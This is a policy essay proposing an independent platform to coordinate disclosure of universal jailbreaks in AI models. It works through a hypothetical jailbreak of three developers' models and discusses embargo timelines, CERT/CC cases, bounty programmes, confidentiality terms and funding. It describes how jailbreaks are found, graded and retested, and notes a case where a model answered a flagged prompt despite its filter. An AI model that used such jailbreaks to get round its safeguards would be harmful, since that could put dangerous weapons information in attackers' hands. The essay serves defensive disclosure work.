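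The public record should also leave out which field Cedar's dangerous answers came from. An attacker could find out by testing the model, but might not think to try, and most of the public can't act on the information. Those who can should be warned privately. If the answers concern biology, they would include DNA synthesis companies and the relevant government bodies. O'Brien and colleagues work through a similar case, in which improvements to an open-source biological design tool make it meaningfully better at designing pathogens. Their coordinator would help governments track such tools' progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

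After the repairs, the researcher can say that she found a universal jailbreak affecting three companies and name its family, but not publish her prompts or transcripts. She still has copies of all 900 transcripts, and the platform has no power to delete them. Staff should explain why the answers are more dangerous than the prompts, ask her to erase the answers about weapons, and offer to help her secure the rest. Her earlier email to Alder may also contain the method, so Alder needs to find it and restrict access to it, even though nobody there has replied.

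## Notifying developers and setting a publication date

Nobody at Alder had answered the researcher's email by the time staff finished deciding what to withhold from the public. Because a warning can go unanswered, the platform has to find everyone who can act on the jailbreak, warn them at the same time, set a publication date, test any fix they make, and then publish or allow more time. In the most dangerous cases, it sends the warning before the grade is ready.

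### Finding everyone affected

A reporter usually names only the models she tested. Once staff have working prompts, they can try the method on the other leading models and find most of the affected developers before telling anyone outside the platform.

Other companies may need a warning too. Longpre and colleagues point out that Claude is available through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. A classifier that protects the website may not protect the rest. With an open-weight model, the companies that host copies may be the only ones that can add a filter.

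Each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently has a 3% chance of leaking the method during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% with eight recipients and about 70% with 40. Staff can limit this risk by sending the method only to those who need it to fix the problem. A host that will install the developer's new filter needs to know when the filter is coming, but doesn't need the prompts.

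### How vendors responded to CERT/CC

CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of jailbreaks in commercial models. For one that affected only OpenAI, it notified the company on 16 December 2024 and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) on 30 January, 45 days later, which matches the waiting period it adopted in 2000. CERT/CC had reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. Its note reported that OpenAI had mitigated the problem and quoted a spokesperson thanking the people who disclosed it, but didn't explain what OpenAI had changed.

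Three months later, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One worked on services from eight companies and the other on services from seven, with almost the same wording each time. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low severity, but thought their reach across so many systems increased the risk. The companies didn't all get the same notice.

| Company | Notice before publication | Response in the note |
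|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 50 days | No statement |
| DeepSeek | 50 days | A statement disputing that this was a vulnerability |
| Meta | 38 days | No statement |
| X | 17 days | No statement |
| Microsoft | No date given | No entry, although the note lists Copilot as affected |

Some of the companies listed without a statement had probably acted, because CERT/CC wrote elsewhere in the note that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. A reader can't tell which companies did so. The ChatGPT-4o note has the same inconsistency. It quotes OpenAI's spokesperson but also records that OpenAI sent no statement. A jailbreak platform should record each company's fix separately and test it instead of relying on a statement.

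DeepSeek replied after three weeks. It said that the internal details the model had seemed to reveal were hallucinations, so nothing had leaked, and that this was a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC's entry for the first jailbreak therefore reads "Not Affected", even though DeepSeek had accepted that its safeguards could be bypassed. The platform's reply form should have separate questions for whether the method worked and whether the company considers it a vulnerability.

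The unequal notice is harder to judge because CERT/CC doesn't explain why X had a third as much time as OpenAI to prepare. Staff may have learned late that X's model was affected, or had trouble finding a contact there. A platform that discovers another affected developer halfway through an embargo could give that developer at least 30 days and keep the original publication date for the others. This works only if each company has its own public record, as Alder, Birch and Cedar do.

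### Fear of liability

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers ignore reports for legal reasons, and there is some indirect evidence for this. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could discourage developers from documenting risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start, and OpenAI backed away from it after public criticism.

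This shows that developers think about liability, but not that anyone told a safety team to leave messages unanswered. An understaffed or disorganised team would also fail to reply, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that this could be part of the explanation.

Ignoring a report may also not protect a company from liability. The researcher still has a copy of the email, which a plaintiff could use to argue that the company received a warning and did nothing. A dated notice from an independent platform would probably be even worse for the company, because it records the warning whether or not the company replies. Evidence of a quick repair, however, might help the company in court.

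A company that replies to the notice may concede facts that a plaintiff would otherwise have to prove, so some lawyers will advise against replying. The platform can make replying easier by asking only whether the company received the notice, whether the method worked and when the company expects to fix the problem. It could add that a reply isn't an admission of fault, although a court might give that statement little weight.

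The publication date should stand whether or not the company replies. If the company doesn't answer within a few days, staff can try another contact, but the embargo should still run from the first notice delivered to an address the company publishes for this purpose. Otherwise, a company could delay publication by ignoring the notice.

### Sharing between competitors

A developer that takes a report seriously may fix its own model without telling anyone else. Longpre and colleagues attribute this partly to competition. A warning would help a rival improve its product and reveal that the developer's own safeguards had failed.

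The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is supposed to overcome this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it regularly, for successful defences as well as jailbreaks, and compare this to companies sharing crash data from autonomous vehicles. Members have a reason to cooperate because each receives the others' findings. They also have an interest in each other's safeguards, since a serious attack using one company's model could bring restrictions on the whole industry.

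A member can't easily tell whether other members are sharing everything they should. If Anthropic hears nothing from Google for three months, Google may have found nothing or may have kept its findings to itself. Members who suspect the latter will probably share less themselves.

An independent platform could check this without seeing the Forum's messages. Whenever it notified a member about a jailbreak that worked on several members' models, it could ask whether the company already knew about it and, if so, who had told it. If another member had known for weeks and told nobody, the agreement would have failed. After a year or so, the platform could publish how often this happened without describing any of the jailbreaks.

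The platform would still have to notify every affected developer itself, because the Forum's agreement covers only its members, and a jailbreak that works on their models may work just as well on others.

### Transluce's 60 days

Under its August 2026 policy, Transluce generally won't delay publishing a security vulnerability in a publicly available system for more than 60 days after notifying the developer. The two can agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. The 60-day limit is a month shorter than Project Zero's 90 days, which seems reasonable for hosted models because their users don't have to install anything.

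Transluce handles behavioural flaws, such as sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users), case by case. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Early publication might well be better for sycophancy, because customers could choose another product and a criminal would learn nothing useful.

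It is unclear which of these two categories jailbreaks belong in. Transluce counts a finding as a security vulnerability only if a specific and feasible technical fix exists, but its policy also lists universal jailbreaks as an example. Google says jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. If Transluce accepted this about a particular jailbreak, the 60-day limit might no longer apply, and the developer whose model is hardest to fix could get the most time. A platform should base its deadline on how dangerous a finding is, and use the public record to address whether it can be fixed.

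Under two of its exceptions, Transluce may give no advance notice to developers that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers, or that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. This makes sense for an evaluator whose own accounts and staff are at risk, because a hostile developer could use the notice period to ban or threaten them. A platform should still warn such developers to protect their users.

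The other exception covers confidentiality agreements. If a developer gives Transluce special access, the terms may prevent Transluce from following its policy. In that case, Transluce promises only to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. A finding made through special access could therefore stay secret for much longer than the same finding made by an outsider with an ordinary account.

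### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce wrote its policy to comply with AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, issued the standard. Transluce's *Governance* page gives the date of issue as 4 December 2025. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during independent evaluations. As Transluce describes it, the requirement sets no deadline and Transluce chose the 60 days itself, so two evaluators could both comply and give developers very different deadlines.

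SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, says it helped develop AEF-1 and has adopted it. It has also published reports on some of these tests separately from the developer, including one on GPT-5.5. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* event page lists speakers from RAND, METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute for the launch, but speaking there doesn't commit an organisation to the standard.

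*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), similarly recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default and enable others to replicate their work where feasible. That is a sensible default for test results, but a working jailbreak still needs a set publication date.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a harsh critic of the Forum, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many of its twelve member organisations have close ties to the AI industry through their funders and staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) adds that AEF-1's checks on employment miss recent jobs and pending offers, and that the standard can't stop developers from using the prospect of future access to influence current evaluations. His main illustration is an invented story about an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company he is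 judging. It shows how a conflict of interest could arise under the rules, but not that any member has softened a result.

An evaluator that wants to be invited to test a developer's next model has a reason to keep extending the publication deadline. A platform can reduce this temptation by listing the only grounds for an extension and publishing every extension it grants.

### What counts as a fix

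The fastest fix is often a new classifier, like the one Anthropic trained to block Amazon's technique. But FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four models it tested, so a developer that blocks one may still be vulnerable to many others. When staff retest, they should therefore include the prompts they held back from the developer.

They should also check that the new safeguard stops the model from answering. When CERT/CC tested the ChatGPT-4o jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the prompt and warned that it violated the usage policy, but still answered it.

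Retraining the model to refuse takes longer and may change its behaviour in other ways. But because the refusal is part of the model, it still works where the classifier doesn't run. Older versions may remain available to business customers, and the repair isn't complete until the developer withdraws or protects those too.

Account controls leave the jailbreak working but make it harder to use. The developer might ask for identification before allowing sensitive requests, or ban accounts that keep sending suspicious ones. Whether this is enough depends on how many attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a developer bans an account after ten suspicious requests and the attempts are independent. Alder's model gives a useful answer in about 30% of attempts, so the attacker has a 97% chance of getting one before the ban. For Birch's model, at 1%, the chance is about 10%, but it rises to 87% for someone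 who can open 20 accounts. The ban therefore helps much more if new accounts are hard to get.

When nobody knows how to fix a flaw without making the model useless for legitimate work, the developer can still restrict the dangerous subject to verified users, send those questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5, or take a feature offline. For an open-weight model, hosts can add filters and the developer can make the next version safer, but neither step changes the copies people have already downloaded, so outside defenders have to do most of the work.

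The public record should label these outcomes separately, because a single label such as "mitigated" could mean any of them. It could call a flaw "repaired" if the method and its variants no longer work when retested, "restricted" if the method still works but the developer has limited who can use the system or for what, and "unrepaired" otherwise.

### For and against a fixed date

A fixed date stops a developer from delaying publication indefinitely. It also encourages researchers to wait, since a jailbreaker who knows that the facts will come out on day 60 has less reason to post the prompts on day 10. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and treat the case as a warning of what happens when vendors overreach with legal threats or break their commitments.

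The main objection to a fixed publication date is that it may arrive before anyone can repair the flaw. Publication would then help attackers, and the people at risk could do little to protect themselves. This is a very good argument against publishing the prompts on a fixed date, but a much weaker one against publishing the model's name, the grade and the repair status. When *Policy Pulse* reported in July that the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, readers learned that the safeguards had failed, but not how.

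If the developer can't repair the flaw, keeping it secret leaves customers and governments relying on a safeguard that doesn't work, possibly for years. If they knew about the flaw, they could press the developer to restrict the model. The benefit of telling them probably outweighs the hint that a public record marked "severe, unrepaired" would give attackers.

Deadlines can also encourage bad fixes. A developer with a week left may install a classifier that blocks the jailbreak along with many ordinary chemistry questions. Staff can discourage this by including harmless requests in the retest and publishing how many more of them the model refuses than before.

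When a jailbreak affects several developers, the platform should publish each company's record separately. If eight companies each have a 90% chance of finishing their repairs on time, independently of the others, all eight will finish on time in only 43% of cases, so a platform that waited for the slowest would miss most of its publication dates. The platform should allow a company one short extension, perhaps 14 days, only if the company has delivered a repair that staff are still testing. If someone leaks the method early, staff should bring the dates forward.

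### Withholding without a coordinator

Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who made the claim about Fable 5 that Anthropic disputed, reportedly announced in July 2026 that he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it. Keeping the prompts private was responsible if the jailbreak worked. But a developer can't learn from an announcement alone what to fix or by when, and readers can't tell whether the jailbreak is real, whether the developer has received the details, or whether a later update has blocked it.

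Attackers learn that a weakness exists, which is roughly what they would learn from a platform's basic record. The public learns much less than it would from that record, because no independent party has tested the claim or will report the outcome.

Pliny could have sent the method to a platform and posted only a case number. Staff would then have tested the method, warned the developers and set a publication date, and he could have proved later that he reported it first. Without a platform, he could have proved part of this by posting a cryptographic fingerprint of his prompts and revealing the text after the developers fixed the flaw. The fingerprint would have proved that he had the prompts in July, but not that they worked.

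### Dates for Alder, Birch and Cedar

Staff receive the researcher's report on day 0 and reproduce the jailbreak on all three models by day 2. They warn the three companies that afternoon, before the specialists have graded the answers. Alder and Birch each learn that the method works on other companies' models, but not which ones.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Day 2 | Day 2 | Day 2 |
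| Temporary protection due | Day 9 | None required | Day 9, from companies that host the model |
| Repair due for retesting | Day 48 | Day 48 | Not possible for copies already downloaded |
| Basic record published | Day 62 | Day 62 | Day 32 |
| Latest date with a grace period | Day 76 | Day 76 | Day 32 |

Alder gets an early deadline for temporary protection because its model so often gives useful answers to questions about chemical weapons. It might restrict those questions for a few weeks while it trains a better repair. That repair is due two weeks before publication so that staff can test it and Alder can correct it if it fails.

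Birch's finding is minor, so it doesn't need emergency measures. Tighter account controls may be enough, in which case its record would say "restricted".

Cedar's record comes out before Alder's because a longer wait wouldn't produce a repair. Thirty days should be enough for hosts to add filters and for staff to warn the suppliers who could stop someone from acting on the model's answers. Publishing both records on the same day might also lead an attacker to guess that they are connected.

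The researcher's email reached Alder nine days before she contacted the platform. Staff don't count those days towards the 60 days, since they can't confirm that anyone at Alder saw the message, but Alder's public record will give both dates. If Alder hasn't delivered a repair by day 62, the platform will publish the record anyway, with the finding marked severe and unrepaired.

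## Paying researchers and funding the platform

The researcher who reported on Alder, Birch and Cedar made 900 attempts on the three models and has to keep her method private for at least two months. If the platform pays her nothing, she may not do it again. The platform needs money for bounties and even more for the staff who check findings. Whoever provides that money may want something in return.

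### What a bounty buys

Developers pay bounties mainly to get more people attacking their models than they could employ. In 2025 Anthropic ran an eight-level challenge to get past its classifiers, offering $10,000 to the first participant to pass every level with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with one universal jailbreak. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system, and four teams won a total of $55,000. One team had a universal jailbreak, one had a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and two used several jailbreaks. Anthropic paid about 18 cents per interaction, because most participants earned nothing.

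Professionals are harder to attract with bounties that pay only for success. Suppose a researcher expects to spend 200 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, with a one in ten chance of success. A $25,000 bounty then pays $12.50 an hour on average, and a $50,000 bounty pays $25. Someone who can do this work could probably earn more by testing ordinary software. A platform could compete by also paying modest fixed fees for well-documented attempts that fail. The documentation would show how much effort each model had withstood.

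A bounty also gives researchers a reason to contact the developer before posting or selling a jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions. A prize for the first finder encourages people to hurry, but someone who finds a different jailbreak a week later has much less reason to report it. Anthropic's current programme avoids this by paying for each new universal jailbreak.

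When testers find nothing, the developer can advertise that result. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak (Insurance Journal, 2026). If such testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, 1,000 hours without one is still compatible with a rate of about one every 330 hours. Ten equally skilled attackers working full time would put in 330 hours in less than a week, and better attackers might need less time. The AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours, although it may not have met Anthropic's definition of universal.

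### The terms in force

The largest rewards are for software flaws. OpenAI raised its security bounties in November 2026, and Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that researchers can earn $100,000 before bonuses for an exceptional finding. The $172,000 in the headline comes from OpenAI's hypothetical example of the new rates, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. In another example, a researcher would earn $51,577, up from $6,500, for finding a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click.

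That is slightly more than OpenAI pays for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards. In *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, OpenAI (2026) raised that reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned a temporary contest into an ongoing private programme. A price also reflects how hard a flaw is to find and who else might buy it, so the similar prices don't prove that OpenAI considers the two flaws equally serious. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement. The announcement included no results from the earlier contest, such as the number of participants or valid findings.

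OpenAI also has a safety bounty, launched in March with *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026). It covers problems such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that takes control of someone else's AI agent. The journalist Tom Quinn put its top reward at $7,500. An injection must work at least half the time to qualify. This makes reports quick to check, because an injection that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. This threshold would be far too high for jailbreaks. Alder's jailbreak, which works 40% of the time, would not qualify, even though an attacker who tried it twice would probably succeed.

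OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI explained when it opened its first bounty programme that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed," as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. This is partly true, but OpenAI now pays for biology jailbreaks, so it evidently finds such reports useful even when a complete fix is difficult.

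Anthropic's closed programme pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological threats. Its first bounty for universal jailbreaks paid up to $15,000. Accepted participants receive a set of harmful test questions and free access to a copy of the current model with its safeguards, so they have permission to test and don't have to risk their own accounts. Anthropic sets the payment at its sole discretion, and pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. Paying more for detail is a reasonable way to measure danger, but it also rewards testers for extracting more weapons information than they need to prove that the safeguards failed.

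Anthropic set up its open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the government shut the model down. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Anthropic was also forming a team to monitor submissions around the clock and promised to share jailbreaks with the government quickly. The programme doesn't pay for reports, so it gives nobody a financial reason to start looking for jailbreaks, though people who have already found one may still report it.

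| Programme | Jailbreaks it accepts | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | None | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI safety bounty | None | $7,500, according to Quinn | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal, biology | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal, biology | $35,000 | Accepted applicants |
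| Anthropic programme for Fable 5 | Cyber | None | Anyone |

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. Outside graders don't seem to penalise companies much for this. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index, the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic.

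### What confidentiality agreements protect

Confidentiality agreements prevent leaks before a flaw is fixed, and they also protect the dangerous test questions that Anthropic gives bounty participants. Secrecy does the public little harm when the safeguards are still unreleased, as they were in an earlier Anthropic bounty, because no customer relies on them yet.

The current agreements go much further than this. Without permission, participants in Anthropic's closed programme can say only that it exists and that they take part, even after Anthropic has fixed the flaw they reported. Anthropic can use, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely. An academic could therefore spend months on a jailbreak, see Anthropic publish it, and still need permission to discuss the rest of the work.

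The effect on other developers is harder to defend, because Anthropic follows a better rule for ordinary software flaws. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each affected organisation. In the terms of its public security bounty, it says it "will never attempt to restrict such disclosures." That bounty excludes jailbreaks, and a researcher who finds a biology jailbreak that works on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may need Anthropic's consent to warn OpenAI.

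Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure, and the timing is consistent with this, since the government had just forced Fable 5 offline. Anthropic might answer that instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the jailbreak is fixed, while other tools can often produce the same output as a cyber jailbreak. This would justify keeping the model's answers secret permanently, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know that a fixed jailbreak existed.

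Even the more open terms can delay publication indefinitely. Anthropic's security bounty supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and sets no deadline for giving it. Researchers in the Fable 5 programme must also agree the timing with Anthropic. If Anthropic didn't answer their emails, researchers would be almost as restricted as if they had signed a confidentiality agreement.

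Some capable people probably refuse to sign such agreements. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objected that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their findings. One said the work suited their interests but signing the agreement was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign one just to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid. Forum comments can't show how many good researchers stay away, and OpenAI's higher reward may have persuaded some of them to sign anyway.

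### A narrower agreement

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep only full prompts and harmful outputs secret permanently. It would preserve nearly all the protection against leaks, but let researchers warn governments and other affected developers. Researchers could also discuss the rest of their findings after a set date.

After what happened to Fable 5, a developer might reasonably worry that the exception for governments would let a researcher take an exaggerated claim to officials and get the developer's model shut down for weeks. If the researcher reported through a platform, officials would receive a tested and graded finding. The exception should still let researchers go straight to the government in an emergency, because a platform can be slow or wrong too.

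If the developer hasn't repaired the flaw, the researcher's confidentiality could sensibly end after the platform's 60 days, when the basic public record appears. The agreement should also let the researcher take a report to the platform immediately if the developer decides it isn't a real jailbreak. She shouldn't publish the prompts yet, because a jailbreak that is too narrow to win a bounty can still be dangerous.

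### What the platform should pay for

Open bounties attract people who hope to be paid for very little work. According to Clubic, curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable reports, many written with AI. OpenAI's security bounty pays up to 15% more for evidence that lets its engineers reproduce a flaw. A jailbreak platform should go further and pay nothing until staff have reproduced the finding.

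Paying separately for every affected model would encourage researchers to run one jailbreak on 20 models and claim 20 payments, for testing that staff can do themselves. It would be better to pay one bounty for the method, based on its most serious result, plus a small supplement for each additional affected developer the researcher identifies. A public price list would let researchers see how much a finding would earn before they submit it, and would make it harder for anyone to demand more money by threatening to publish.

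Bounties shouldn't come directly from the developer whose model failed. If Alder had to pay $40,000 for a severe finding and $1,000 for a minor one, it would have another reason to dispute the grade. A shared fund removes that incentive but gives the platform a smaller one to grade findings too low, because doing so would save it money. The platform should keep the bounty fund separate from its operating budget, so that money saved on bounties can't be spent on salaries.

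### Who could put pressure on the platform

Bounties would probably be a smaller part of the budget than staff. A platform that confirmed 120 findings a year and paid an average of $5,000 for each would spend $600,000 on bounties, while twenty staff at $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $4 million. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to fund the bounties, but the platform would still have to find most of its money elsewhere.

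**Levies on developers.** The companies that profit from the models could pay for the whole platform. If five developers split the $4.6 million equally, each would pay $920,000, and if one left, the platform would lose the funding for more than four staff. If payment were voluntary, any developer could threaten to withdraw just before the platform published an embarrassing record. Developers could also decline to pay and still benefit, since the platform would have to warn them anyway.

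A compulsory levy would solve both problems, but it would need a law. A partial precedent is the board that the US Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies, funded mainly by compulsory fees on those companies. The levy should depend on a developer's size, because a fee for each finding would give developers a reason to contest findings and the platform a reason to produce more of them. Developers could still lobby politicians to cut the levy, but they would have to do so publicly.

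**Sale of early access.** 0DIN's income from early access doesn't depend on the developers' goodwill. But customers pay for the head start, so a platform using this model would earn more by publishing later, and any customer could leak the prompts. Before selling access, the platform would have to set each publication date and warn all affected developers for free. It could more safely sell a service that tests a customer's own chatbot without revealing the prompts, but it would then be judging its own clients' products.

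**Philanthropy.** Grants could start the platform quickly, without a new law or any customers. Critics would probably object to any donor with ties to the AI industry, as Bak-Coleman did with the AI Evaluator Forum. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer mild findings, while one who fears an AI catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. Staff can notice these preferences even if donors never state them, particularly when a grant is up for renewal. The platform could limit donors' influence by taking no more than a fifth of its budget from any one of them and keeping a year's costs in reserve.

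Government funding can support a respected coordinator for decades, as it has with CERT/CC, which began with money from the US military's research agency. But a security agency might keep jailbreaks for its own use, and an official in a dispute with one developer might want a severe grade to justify a ban. The money can also run out. In April 2025, the US government extended MITRE's contract to run the CVE list only hours before it expired. Funding from several governments would make the platform less dependent on any one of them, but the platform would take longer to set up.

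A mixture of funding sources seems best. Several donors could pay for the first two or three years while developers contribute to the bounty fund, and a levy could replace the grants if the platform proves useful. Selling early access is the worst option for a public body because it would profit from delaying publication. The other three sources also create pressure, but a platform can limit it by adopting rules before the first difficult case arises.

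### Rules that limit the pressure

The most important rule is a right to publish. Every funding agreement should state that funding gives the funder no right to see findings early, change grades or postpone records. A developer that funds the platform and has a flaw to fix would get the same warning as any other affected developer. Payment several years in advance makes the right to publish much more credible, because a funder can't immediately punish the platform by withholding money.

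Disclosing its funding helps readers judge the platform, but it doesn't stop funders from applying pressure. The platform should list each funder, the amount and any conditions, and note in a developer's public record whether that developer contributes. It could also test its own fairness by having the specialists who judge the answers blind give a provisional grade, then publishing how those grades compare with the final ones. If final grades fell below provisional ones more often for funders than for other developers, readers would have good reason to suspect favouritism. With only a few dozen findings a year, it might take several years to tell a real difference from chance.

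An independent board would appoint the director and protect the staff from pressure from funders. Developers' engineers can advise on technical questions, but they shouldn't vote on grades, budgets or appointments. Board members should serve fixed terms and come from groups with different interests, such as security researchers, biosecurity specialists and consumer organisations. The board shouldn't be able to dismiss the director for publishing a record that followed the rules.

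Anyone who owns shares in the developer, worked there in the past two years or is discussing a job there should be recused, meaning they take no part in the case. Bak-Coleman found gaps in how AEF-1 handles recent jobs and pending offers. These conflicts are likely to be common because few people have the right skills. A strict rule could leave the platform with nobody to grade a chemistry finding, so it needs a list of outside specialists to call on.

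### Paying for the jailbreak of Alder, Birch and Cedar

Suppose the platform's price list gives $40,000 for a severe finding and $1,000 for each additional developer affected. The researcher's finding is severe and affects two additional developers, so she earns $42,000. She gets half once the grade is settled and half on day 62, when Alder's and Birch's records are due, provided she has kept the method private. If Alder gets a 14-day extension, the researcher still gets the second half on day 62, because a developer's delay shouldn't cost her anything.

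The shared fund pays the researcher, so her payment doesn't depend on Birch's own bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, or on whether Cedar's model is open-weight. She signs the narrower agreement before the first payment. It allows her to describe the finding in general terms after both repairs or on day 62, whichever comes first. She may name the family of technique only after both repairs. Her prompts stay confidential until the platform releases them in its yearly review.

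Alder provides 30% of the fund, and its public record includes how much it contributes. One of the platform's graders left Alder eight months ago, so she takes no part in the case. If Alder stops paying after the record is published, the platform will update its list of funders and give the date.

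## Publishing results that hold developers to account

On day 62, the platform publishes its record of the researcher's jailbreak of Alder's model. Alder restricted some questions on day 8 and delivered a fix on day 45. The fix blocked the prompts Alder had received, but not the ones the platform's staff had kept back for the retest. Alder's engineers broadened the fix, and the second version passed on day 61.

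### The finished record

Nine of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow public disclosure, but they collect such different information that readers would struggle to compare companies. The platform therefore uses the same fields for every finding.

| Field | Alder's record |
|---|---|
| Model | Alder's main hosted model, with its version number |
| Found by | An independent researcher, who asked to stay anonymous |
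| Earlier warning | She emailed Alder nine days before day 0 and got an automated reply |
| Platform's notice | Day 2 |
| Severity | Severe |
| How often it worked | Detailed answers in 120 of 300 attempts; specialists thought 18 of 24 sampled answers would help an attacker |
| Temporary protection | Day 8 |
| Status | Repaired on day 61, 59 days after the notice |
| Retest | No successes in 300 attempts, each with a different request |
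| Side effects | The model refuses 9 of 200 harmless science questions, up from 4 |
| Family of technique | Not public at this stage |
| Other affected models | Not public at this stage |
| Prompts | Secret, with a yearly review |
| Model's answers | Permanently secret |
| Funding and conflicts | Alder provides 30% of the bounty fund; a grader who used to work there took no part |
| Alder's reply | "The method worked, but our monitoring would have caught most people who tried it, so 'severe' is too high. Our logs show no misuse." |
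| Staff note | Staff did not test Alder's monitoring or see its logs |

Alder saw a draft and corrected the version number. It also asked for a lower grade. Staff refused, so the record includes Alder's objection in its own words. The record also includes a staff note because readers need to know which facts the platform tested and which came from the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and at the lower levels auditors depend more on what the company tells them. Staff can show a similar dependence in a jailbreak record by labelling each claim they couldn't check.

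Birch's record appears on the same day, with the finding marked minor and the status "restricted". Birch now bans suspicious accounts sooner, but the method still works on its model, so staff can't yet reveal the type of technique or the link between the companies. Every new record has the same "not public at this stage" entries, even when no other model has the flaw, so an attacker can't infer anything from them. Staff also leave out the subject of the dangerous answers.

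"Repaired" applies only to the version that staff tested. When Alder releases a major update, staff retest the jailbreak, record the date, and reopen the case if the jailbreak works again.

### Who would act on it

A company choosing between models could use the records to compare how developers handle severe findings. But companies that buy models have less reason to care about jailbreaks than about most product flaws. A bank suffers if its chatbot gives customers bad advice, but probably not if a stranger uses the same model to plan a chemical attack, so it has little selfish reason to pay more for a safer model.

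Governments are more promising customers because they also have to protect the public. Brundage and colleagues want them to include audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for health and defence. A purchasing rule could also exclude any model with a severe finding open for more than 60 days. Insurers could charge the developer of such a model more, if their policies cover harm from AI.

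Published results could help regulators ask better questions. An official who reads Alder's record can ask why nobody answered the researcher's email and why the first repair was too narrow. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think independent data would also give regulators a basis for compulsory repair deadlines, since a legislature that knows how long repairs usually take can set a limit developers can meet.

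Journalists would mostly report comparisons, because "Alder took twice as long as its rivals" makes a better headline than a page of test results. Such reports would put pressure on developers, but they would often give the platform's figures without the caveats.

A public platform may have its largest effect on developers before it publishes anything. A developer that expects a public record has a reason to answer its safety email, keep engineers available for repairs and test a model harder before release. The same threat of publication makes deadlines work for software flaws. This early effect is also the hardest to measure, because a jailbreak that the developer prevents never gets a record.

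### What happened when researchers named companies

The best evidence that naming companies changes their behaviour comes from facial analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software was about 99% accurate for white men but wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women. *Gender Shades* named the three companies that sold it: IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (the maker of Face++).

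*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4% |
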